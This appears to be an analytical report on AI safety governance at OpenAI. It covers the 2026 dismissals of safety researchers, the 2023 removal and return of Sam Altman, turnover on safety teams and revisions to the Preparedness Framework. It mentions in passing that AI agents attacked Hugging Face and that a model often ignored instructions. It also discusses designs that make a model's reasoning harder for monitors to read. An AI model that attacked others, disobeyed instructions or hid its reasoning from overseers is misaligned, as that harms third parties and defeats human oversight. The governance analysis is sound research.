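Executives often object that a company that slows down alone will lose to its rivals. The demand also met this objection, because a government rule could slow every company. But the signatories addressed the government and did not threaten to quit, so no employer had to give them anything.

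Two months later, in September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing. On 12 September, Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access, as Anthropic had already said it would. At the end of the month, leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to regulate themselves. OpenAI also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and cancelled the release of Astra 6.1. Even so, it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, an update of a different model, that same week.

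The letter may have influenced how executives described their response more than what they did. It gave them a word to use and showed them that many of their own staff wanted a slowdown. But the rogue agents are a strong rival explanation for both the letter and what followed it. OpenAI said it cancelled Astra 6.1 because the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, problems that would have existed without the letter. The endorsements came after the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, and a damaging outside report on the Hugging Face attack.

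### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been active in groups with members from different companies. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led the writing of a paper on chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. They argued that developers should preserve people's ability to read this reasoning and catch a model planning something harmful. Wang was a co-author, along with leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

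*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried in Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid these designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he removed company secrets before showing it to Greenblatt, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.

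Korbak's contacts were part of his job. OpenAI had agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate the Hugging Face attack, and made Korbak the main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' records. Inside OpenAI, people disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access.

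On 1 September an article in The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

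A week after that, the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also wanted clear rules for working with outside safety groups. OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October, in a statement that Financial Express reprinted, that they agreed about monitoring and remained committed to outside assessors. But they alleged "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. The two accounts differ on most of what matters:

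| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They violated clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | OpenAI told Korbak and Balesni that it objected to how they dealt with outside safety groups, and told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email |
| Did they reveal secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information; OpenAI has given no public details | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside |
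| Did they have permission? | OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had clearance to talk to Greenblatt |
| Did safety advocacy play a part? | No | They believe the stated reasons were a pretext |

Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni communicated with Greenblatt, that they used Signal, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. Wang says that OpenAI had once given her access to the inbox for recruiting, that she had asked the company to remove that access, and that she reported her mistake immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. This makes the reason Wang says she was given harder to understand. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three researchers deny being its source.

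The researchers have some grounds for their suspicion. All three had pressed OpenAI on matters that could slow or constrain its work, and they say they never received a written explanation. But OpenAI had tolerated open criticism for weeks. An AFP report in The Standard quotes a post by Balesni on 10 September saying that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and a post by Korbak the next day saying that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI would also have had a reason to investigate a leak that might help competitors, even if the people involved had never mentioned safety.

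Balesni himself partly hoped for another explanation, that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The most useful evidence would show how OpenAI treated other employees who messaged outsiders on Signal but had not campaigned on safety. If they kept their jobs, retaliation would look much more likely.

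In a letter dated 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

Contact with outsiders continued after the dismissals, but by late November it was under closer company control. Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull away from METR, but on 16 November OpenAI named METR as one of four organisations that would place assessors inside the company. However, Apollo Research, another of the four, had to inform OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with staff outside an approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak also said former colleagues had become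 afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns, though such fear is difficult to measure from outside.

### The dismissals of 2024

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over outside contacts before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Izmailov had worked there too before moving to research on reasoning. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had helped remove Altman the previous November.

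Aschenbrenner disputed the charge. According to the Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had previously raised concerns about the company's security with the board, and he considered the leak a pretext for firing him. Much less is public about Izmailov's case, so the two men may have lost their jobs for different reasons.

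In both the Aschenbrenner case and the 2026 case, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers after a leak investigation, and the best-known of them said the company had used ordinary consultation as an excuse to remove a critic. Aschenbrenner knew which document OpenAI objected to, so outsiders could at least argue about whether sharing it deserved dismissal, but in 2026 OpenAI cited a further breach without describing it. The 2026 contacts were also closer to official business, because OpenAI itself had brought in METR.

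General concern about leaks is a plausible rival explanation for the 2024 dismissals. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* notes that OpenAI had advertised for an "insider risk investigator" by mid-January, after months of leaks about Altman's removal. But Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted the two men among eight safety-minded people who had recently left. Most of the other six had resigned, so the dismissals probably did little to shrink the group. They may have mattered more as a warning to those who stayed.

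### The case for and against outside contacts

The strongest argument for outside contacts is that a developer can miss, or prefer not to see, its own mistakes. METR and Redwood's investigation revealed the scale of the Hugging Face attack and how badly the agents had behaved. Outsiders also don't depend on the company for promotion. The contacts help evaluators too. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told the US broadcaster NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their own blind spots.

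Some safety problems also require agreement among competitors. If one company stops using an opaque but powerful design, another may gain an advantage by adopting it. Researchers who know and trust their counterparts elsewhere can draft a common rule before executives are ready to negotiate one. Greenblatt and Balesni were trying to draft such a rule.

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict such contacts. The design of a model may be worth billions of dollars, and a careless remark could help a competitor or a hostile government copy it. An outside researcher may also advise several rivals. Disappearing messages, which Korbak called a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, protect a conversation if somebody steals a phone, but they also prevent the employer from checking later what its staff revealed and whether anyone broke the rules.

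Informal groups would raise concerns about accountability even if nobody leaked anything. Their members may share funders, friends and assumptions about the future, and may put the group's aims ahead of those of their employer or the public. Nobody elected them, and outsiders often cannot tell who belongs. Heclo raised this concern about issue networks. It applies equally to groups that favour faster development, and executives who decide in private are hardly more accountable to the public than the researchers who lobby them.

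Clear written permission would reduce the risk of leaks and the fear of arbitrary punishment. Anthropic moved in that direction in October 2026, when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" and told its own employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, including model architecture, which it excluded because of the risk of leaks. The architecture exception protects Anthropic's most valuable secrets, but it could keep METR from learning early about the kind of design change that Balesni and Greenblatt wanted companies to avoid.

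## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had the formal authority to do so, but late the following Tuesday they agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

### How the directors built their case

The board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A majority was four, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman.

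Sutskever testified under oath about his part in the dismissal in October 2025. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a forum post, reproduces some of the testimony. He said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of those who remained were "not obviously friendly with Sam". If two more of Altman's supporters had still held seats, the four votes against him would have been only half of a board of eight.

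Sutskever took his concerns to the independent directors, and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He believed the board should dismiss Altman. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions, and he sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. A second memo criticised Brockman.

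Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever believed what she told him without checking it. For example, he wrote that Altman's previous employer, the startup investor Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but did not know whether they did. He later said the board had rushed the process because its members were inexperienced.

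### From Friday to Tuesday

In the statement that OpenAI (2023) published on Friday, the directors said they had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job. They gave no other reason and no example. They made Murati interim chief executive, removed Brockman as chairman but kept him as an employee, and predicted a "seamless transition".

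Brockman quit the same day. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers were also leaving: research director Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor, and Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating the risks of AI. Sutskever had not expected staff to feel strongly either way.

Over the weekend, executives and investors pressed the directors to reverse their decision. At one meeting, according to Sutskever, executives argued that OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Murati also moved to rehire Altman, as Fortune (2023) reported. On Sunday night the directors refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's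 largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them.

On Monday, staff circulated a letter threatening to accept that offer unless every director resigned and the board reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever was among them. He had told staff on Sunday night that Altman would definitely not return, but publicly apologised within hours, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*.

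After Altman and Brockman left the board, three of the four remaining directors still opposed reinstating Altman even though Sutskever had changed his mind. On Monday the three were prepared to find out whether staff would really quit, but by late Tuesday they had given in. DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) lists the new board as D'Angelo and two newcomers, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

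### Why the board gave way

Investors were already angry on Saturday, but the directors still refused to reinstate Altman on Sunday night. Microsoft's offer, the staff letter and talk of legal action by investors all came between that refusal and Tuesday's agreement, so they are the likeliest causes of the reversal. The earlier pressure continued, however, and may have worn the directors down.

The letter was signed by 97% of staff, compared with nearly 5% for Google's Maven letter. That support threatened the purpose of the dismissal as well as the business. The independent directors held no shares, so a fall in OpenAI's value would not have cost them money. But if nearly everyone had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have continued similar work under Altman, and the nonprofit board would have had no say in it. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified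 that he had signed to try to save the company from destruction, according to CBS News. His testimony is direct evidence that the threat of mass departures changed one director's mind, but the others may have had different reasons.

Microsoft's offer made the threat more believable because it would keep the staff together under Altman. Without it, they could still have found work elsewhere, since the head of Salesforce had publicly offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, but they would probably have scattered. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had "assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", but Fortune (2023) noted that details of the new research unit were unclear and that even Altman's move was reportedly not final. Because the offer was part of the signatories' threat, nobody can say how many would have signed without it.

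Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put the deal in doubt, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023). The Loadstar quotes The Information as reporting that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected either no sale or a lower price. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, reported that the sale was back on track once the board had reinstated Altman. The deal closed in February 2024.

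The share sale gave staff who held shares a reason to want Altman back, but moving to Microsoft would have left them with shares in a company that had lost its workforce. Financial interest therefore explains the signatures better than it explains any willingness to quit, which was never tested because the board gave in. Comparing employees who had shares to sell with those who had none would normally help measure the effect of money, but only 23 people did not sign, too few for a useful comparison.

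The directors' silence made the other pressures harder to resist. Staff had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details. The directors had 52 pages of allegations, but releasing them would have exposed Murati as the main source and shown how little anyone had checked. A fuller explanation might have won over some employees in the first two days, but it might not have been enough, because Sutskever and Murati, who knew the evidence best, both ended up supporting Altman's return.

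Most plausibly, the letter and Microsoft's offer together forced the reversal, while the share sale and the lack of explanation helped the letter attract so many signatures. The evidence is not enough to show how much each factor contributed.

The directors still had some bargaining power, because the signatories needed them to appoint their own successors. The staff had demanded that every director leave, but D'Angelo stayed. Neither Altman nor Brockman immediately regained a board seat, and the new board promised an independent review. Microsoft also had influence over the settlement. At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about his conditions for returning, which he said included a new board vetted with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

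### The investigation and the Musk trial

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review the dismissal. Its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, investigating fully or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

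OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not release the full report. Outsiders therefore cannot check the summary against the evidence. Taylor and Summers also had an interest in findings that supported the agreement that brought Altman back, because they had joined the board under it. But Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

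The trial made more of the evidence public. Musk, a co-founder who now owned a competing AI company, had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. His lawyers used the events of November 2023 to attack Altman's honesty.

On 18 May 2026 the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that Musk had wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. He said he would appeal. That summer, International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described a different appeal, which his company xAI had brought over alleged theft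 of trade secrets.

The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the jury had no reason to decide whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman. The testimony is useful regardless of the result, but witnesses were recalling events from at least two years earlier, under questioning from lawyers who wanted to win the case. Sutskever also had a continuing financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

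### A dispute over safety or over candour

The directors may have dismissed the chief executive either out of caution, to stop him from moving too fast, or because they no longer believed what he told them.

The directors' own explanations mostly support the second reading. Their 2023 statement was about candour and mentioned no model they wanted to delay or safety rule they wanted to change. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*.

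Murati also testified about Altman's management, saying he would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Much of Sutskever's memo made similar complaints, such as that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

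Support for Altman also did not depend strictly on whether employees worked on safety. Madry, whose job was to evaluate risks, left on the first day. Even if all 23 employees who did not sign the letter worked on AGI safety, about seven of the roughly 30 AGI safety staff in Kokotajlo's estimate must have signed. They may have wanted Altman back or feared losing a place to do safety research.

But safety was part of the dispute. One section of the memo, concerning GPT-4 Turbo, accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion on the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through that review or whether Altman had opposed it. His uncertainty weakens the allegation, but its inclusion in the memo shows that safety procedures were among his concerns. He also said Altman's conduct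 was "not conducive to safe AGI", according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*.

The directors' actions after the dismissal also support the safety reading. Sutskever testified that during the first weekend the directors held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI's more safety-focused rival, and discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever opposed the idea but remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner wrote that she had not arranged the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support.

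Relations between Toner and Altman were already poor. In October 2023 she had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. A struggle for control of the board may therefore have affected the timing of the dismissal, whatever the directors thought about safety.

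On this evidence, distrust was the immediate reason for the dismissal, and concern about safety made the distrust more serious. A board that relies on its chief executive for information cannot judge whether a model is safe to release if it doubts what he says. The directors could believe this without objecting to any particular model. The case that the dismissal was about safety would be much stronger with evidence that the directors had tried to delay a release before November and that Altman had misled them to prevent the delay.

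### What changed at OpenAI

The board's membership changed almost completely within four months:

| Date | Directors |
|---|---|
| Before the dismissal | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After the dismissal | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| 29 November 2023 | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo |
| March 2024 | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

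Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board in November. The old board had included academics and researchers, whereas the new directors had backgrounds in business and technology, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board*. The three outsiders who joined in March 2024 had led the Gates Foundation, Sony Entertainment and the grocery delivery company Instacart. A company worth $86 billion would probably have recruited experienced executives anyway, but the crisis explains why they replaced Toner and McCauley instead of joining them.

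In March 2024 the new board also adopted governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, and created an anonymous whistleblower hotline. In May, OpenAI set up a body specifically for safety, the Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman. He left it in September, when it became a board oversight committee under Zico Kolter with the power to delay releases, so directors could hold back a model without dismissing anyone. The November 2023 crisis may have encouraged this change, but so may the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike in May 2024 and the criticism that followed.

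Altman's opponents mostly lost influence. Toner and McCauley left the board at once. Sutskever also lost his seat, and in a message OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman said only that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue to work there. Sutskever "seemed to disappear" afterwards, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). He later testified that he had left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company, so his departure may not have resulted entirely from the failed dismissal. Pachocki, who had walked out on the first day and returned with Altman, now holds Sutskever's former post as chief scientist.

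Murati returned to her role as chief technology officer, even though she had supplied most of the evidence against Altman. D'Angelo kept his seat through every change of the board and later joined the safety committee.

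## Turnover in senior safety posts and the breaking up of safety teams

After the board and the chief executive, the head of safety usually has the most influence over how cautious a developer is, even though someone in that post can normally only make recommendations.

### What a head of safety controls

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first frontier safety framework, describes such a job in unusual detail. OpenAI gave the technical work to a new Preparedness team under Aleksander Madry, who had considerable control over its agenda. His staff designed the tests, scored the models, forecast new dangers and could propose additional ones for the company to track. They were to send a monthly report to OpenAI's leadership, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across OpenAI.

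Safety staff had an indirect say over releases. OpenAI promised not to release a model that, with safeguards in place, still scored above "medium" for any tracked danger. The advisory group would consider the safety team's evidence and recommend what to do, but the chief executive, or someone he designated, made the decision and could do so without the group. Only the board could reverse it.

If a senior safety post is vacant, testing can continue, but nobody has the job of proposing new tests, defending the budget or pressing the chief executive to act on an unwelcome result. An acting head can do these things but has less authority, because colleagues who dislike a request may wait for the next head. Moving the post down the hierarchy adds a manager who can soften or delay a warning.

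### Vacancies and short tenures in government

Turnover data is better for US government posts than for AI companies. In *Vacant Offices* (2009), the law professor Anne Joseph O'Connell found that posts requiring Senate approval were vacant or held only by an acting official roughly 15–25% of the time between 1977 and 2005. She argued that vacancies lead to inaction, confuse career staff and make agencies harder to hold to account. In *A Government of Strangers* (1977), Hugh Heclo found that undersecretaries and assistant secretaries stayed about 22 months on average.

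David Lewis, a co-author of the civil service study described earlier, compared the performance of federal programmes in *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), using grades given by the George W. Bush administration. Programmes under career managers scored higher than those under political appointees, and managers with long tenures and experience in the same bureau tended to do better. Appointees had more education and more varied careers, but these made no measurable difference to the scores. Part of the link between tenure and scores may arise because managers stay longer in programmes that already work well.

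OpenAI's heads of Preparedness have served much shorter terms than these officials. Madry held the post for about nine months, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela for about eight, and Dylan Scandinaro for five or six, an average of under eight months. Between Candela and Scandinaro, OpenAI had no publicly named head of Preparedness for about ten months, or about 30% of the time between October 2023 and July 2026.

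Other staff evidently kept OpenAI's safety procedure running during the vacancy. In July 2025, OpenAI for the first time treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as highly capable in biology and chemistry, and applied the stricter safeguards that its rules required. A permanent head might have mattered more for work that no procedure required, such as looking for new dangers, but outsiders cannot see whether this work suffered.

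### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

In 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work among three teams. Safety Systems handled the safe release of current models, Superalignment worked on the safety of far more capable future systems, and Preparedness measured catastrophic risks. The company has since created two more teams and closed or reorganized most of the five.

| Team | Dates | Head | What happened to the work |
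|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 – May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Moved to other teams |
| AGI Readiness | Closed October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Economists moved to the chief economist, some projects to Mission Alignment, other staff to various teams |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 – early 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Seven staff moved to other teams |
| Preparedness | October 2023 – present, or July 2026 (disputed) | Madry, to July 2024; Candela, to March 2025; vacant; Scandinaro, February – July 2026 | Divided by subject, under the head of safety |
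| Safety Systems | 2023 – present | Lilian Weng, to 2024; Johannes Heidecke, to July 2026; Saachi Jain | Under a vice president of research and safety since July 2026 |

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, to which it had promised 20% of its computing power, after both of the team's leaders resigned. It also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how the company and society should prepare for AGI, when Brundage resigned after more than six years at OpenAI.

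Brundage's job had already shrunk before he left OpenAI, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). He had once worked on safety testing methods and on national and international governance, but by the end he dealt only with AGI. OpenAI hired experienced political staff to run other parts of its policy work, and a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, took over the economists on Brundage's team. Meyer suggests that losing them may have been what finally led Brundage to leave. Meyer adds that fast-growing technology companies often put senior newcomers above early employees, so the change was not necessarily aimed at safety.

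Brundage gave different reasons for leaving. He wanted to publish with fewer restrictions, and he thought that people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from the industry. He wrote that no leading developer was ready for AGI, but added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. OpenAI offered him money, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work, which suggests a fairly friendly parting, though he had already lost much of his influence inside the company.

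OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team while the team's leader, Achiam, was still at the company. A leader's resignation can give a company an occasion to close a team, but this team closed without one. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had reassigned the staff and given Achiam the title of "chief futurist". He had reportedly left by August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team Superalignment's successor, but Platformer describes its purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. The team had seven people doing that job, so it could hardly have replaced a large technical research programme.

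Safety Systems had a steadier history. Heidecke led it for about two years, close to Heclo's average for senior officials. In July 2026 Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job now covered both research and safety. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. Heidecke left, and Jain became interim head under Glaese. By mid-August, OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety, without "interim".

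Departures also continued below the top post. David Robinson left OpenAI in autumn 2026. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* calls him the leader of Safety Systems, but he worked on safety transparency, so he was probably one of several team leaders within Safety Systems. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* says he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, so he probably knew better than most how OpenAI explained its risks to the public.

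### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead AI safety. Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said the two would make changes across the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded his team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's AI agents attacked Hugging Face. It said senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the changes as "streamlining" before its planned stock market listing.

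On 18 August OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier article and said it understood that Scandinaro's departure from the post was the only change. The Next Web added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) but left the original text in place, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

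OpenAI and the Financial Times agree that senior staff divide the work by subject and that nobody has Scandinaro's old job. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. OpenAI's description is fair if the three leaders share staff and produce one joint assessment for Jain, but the Financial Times's is better if each works mainly for a different research group. OpenAI has not published an organisation chart or the leaders' names, either of which would help settle the question.

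OpenAI had divided Preparedness work before. When Candela left the post in spring 2025, a spokesperson said that several teams were already sharing it. OpenAI then hired one person to lead the work in 2026 and went back to several leaders within six months. None of these arrangements lasted long enough for anyone to learn much about how well it worked.

### The 2023 and 2025 frameworks compared

OpenAI replaced its first framework in April 2025, while the head of Preparedness's post was vacant. The main clauses of the 2023 text and of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compare as follows:

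| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked dangers | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Release | Only if risk is "medium" or lower after safeguards | A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
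| Further development | Only if risk is "high" or lower after safeguards | A "Critical" model needs safeguards during development; OpenAI will halt work until it has specified them |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing more than doubles | Before each covered release, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Regular reports | Monthly, from Preparedness to the advisory group, leadership and board | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, to the advisory group |
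| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the tests and safeguards | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and testers are available |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least once a year | None in the main text |
| A competitor's unsafe release | No provision | OpenAI may lower its own safeguards, on conditions |
| Suspected breaches | No specific procedure | Any employee can report one, and OpenAI will investigate |

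The removal of persuasion attracted the most attention, including in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). In 2023 OpenAI had warned that a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests would be a weapon for controlling nation-states. In 2025 it said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would handle political manipulation through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, partly because secrecy laws make them hard to study outside government.

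OpenAI raised its threshold for chemical and biological threats but lowered one for cyberattacks. In 2023, a model that helped an expert create any new chemical or biological threat counted as high risk. In 2025, help for experts counted only if the threat was both new and highly dangerous, which put the model in the Critical class. For cyberattacks, the 2023 text classed a model as critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 text required this only for many hardened, critical systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first Critical model, because it could break into "many well-protected systems". Astra might not have met the 2023 test, though both versions also cover models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

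The condition for release became vaguer. The "medium" score came with at least some published examples, whereas "sufficiently minimize" depends on what the advisory group considers sufficient. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critic objects that the rules specify no level of assurance and so are not much of a commitment. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions the text demands, encourages, allows or refuses, and reached the conclusion in their title. The 2023 version had much of the same weakness, since leadership already had the final decision.

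Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor.

### Did new leaders cause the new rules?

The vacancy began too late to explain much of the 2025 text. According to an OpenAI spokesperson, Candela was closely involved in preparing it, and he left the post only about three weeks before publication. Candela had replaced Madry early enough that the change could have affected the text. OpenAI told staff in July 2024 that Madry would have a "bigger role" in research on reasoning, though a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job seemed less prominent.

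OpenAI also reorganised its safety governance early enough that the change could have influenced its April framework. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) was still describing a Preparedness team that identified, forecast and measured catastrophic risks. At about that time Sandhini Agarwal took charge of the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI consolidated safety governance under the group. The main text of the April framework does not mention a Preparedness team.

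Turnover and reorganisation probably did change the clauses of OpenAI's policy that set out who does what. OpenAI rearranged its staff and then wrote rules to match. For example, it was no longer obvious who should write the monthly report.

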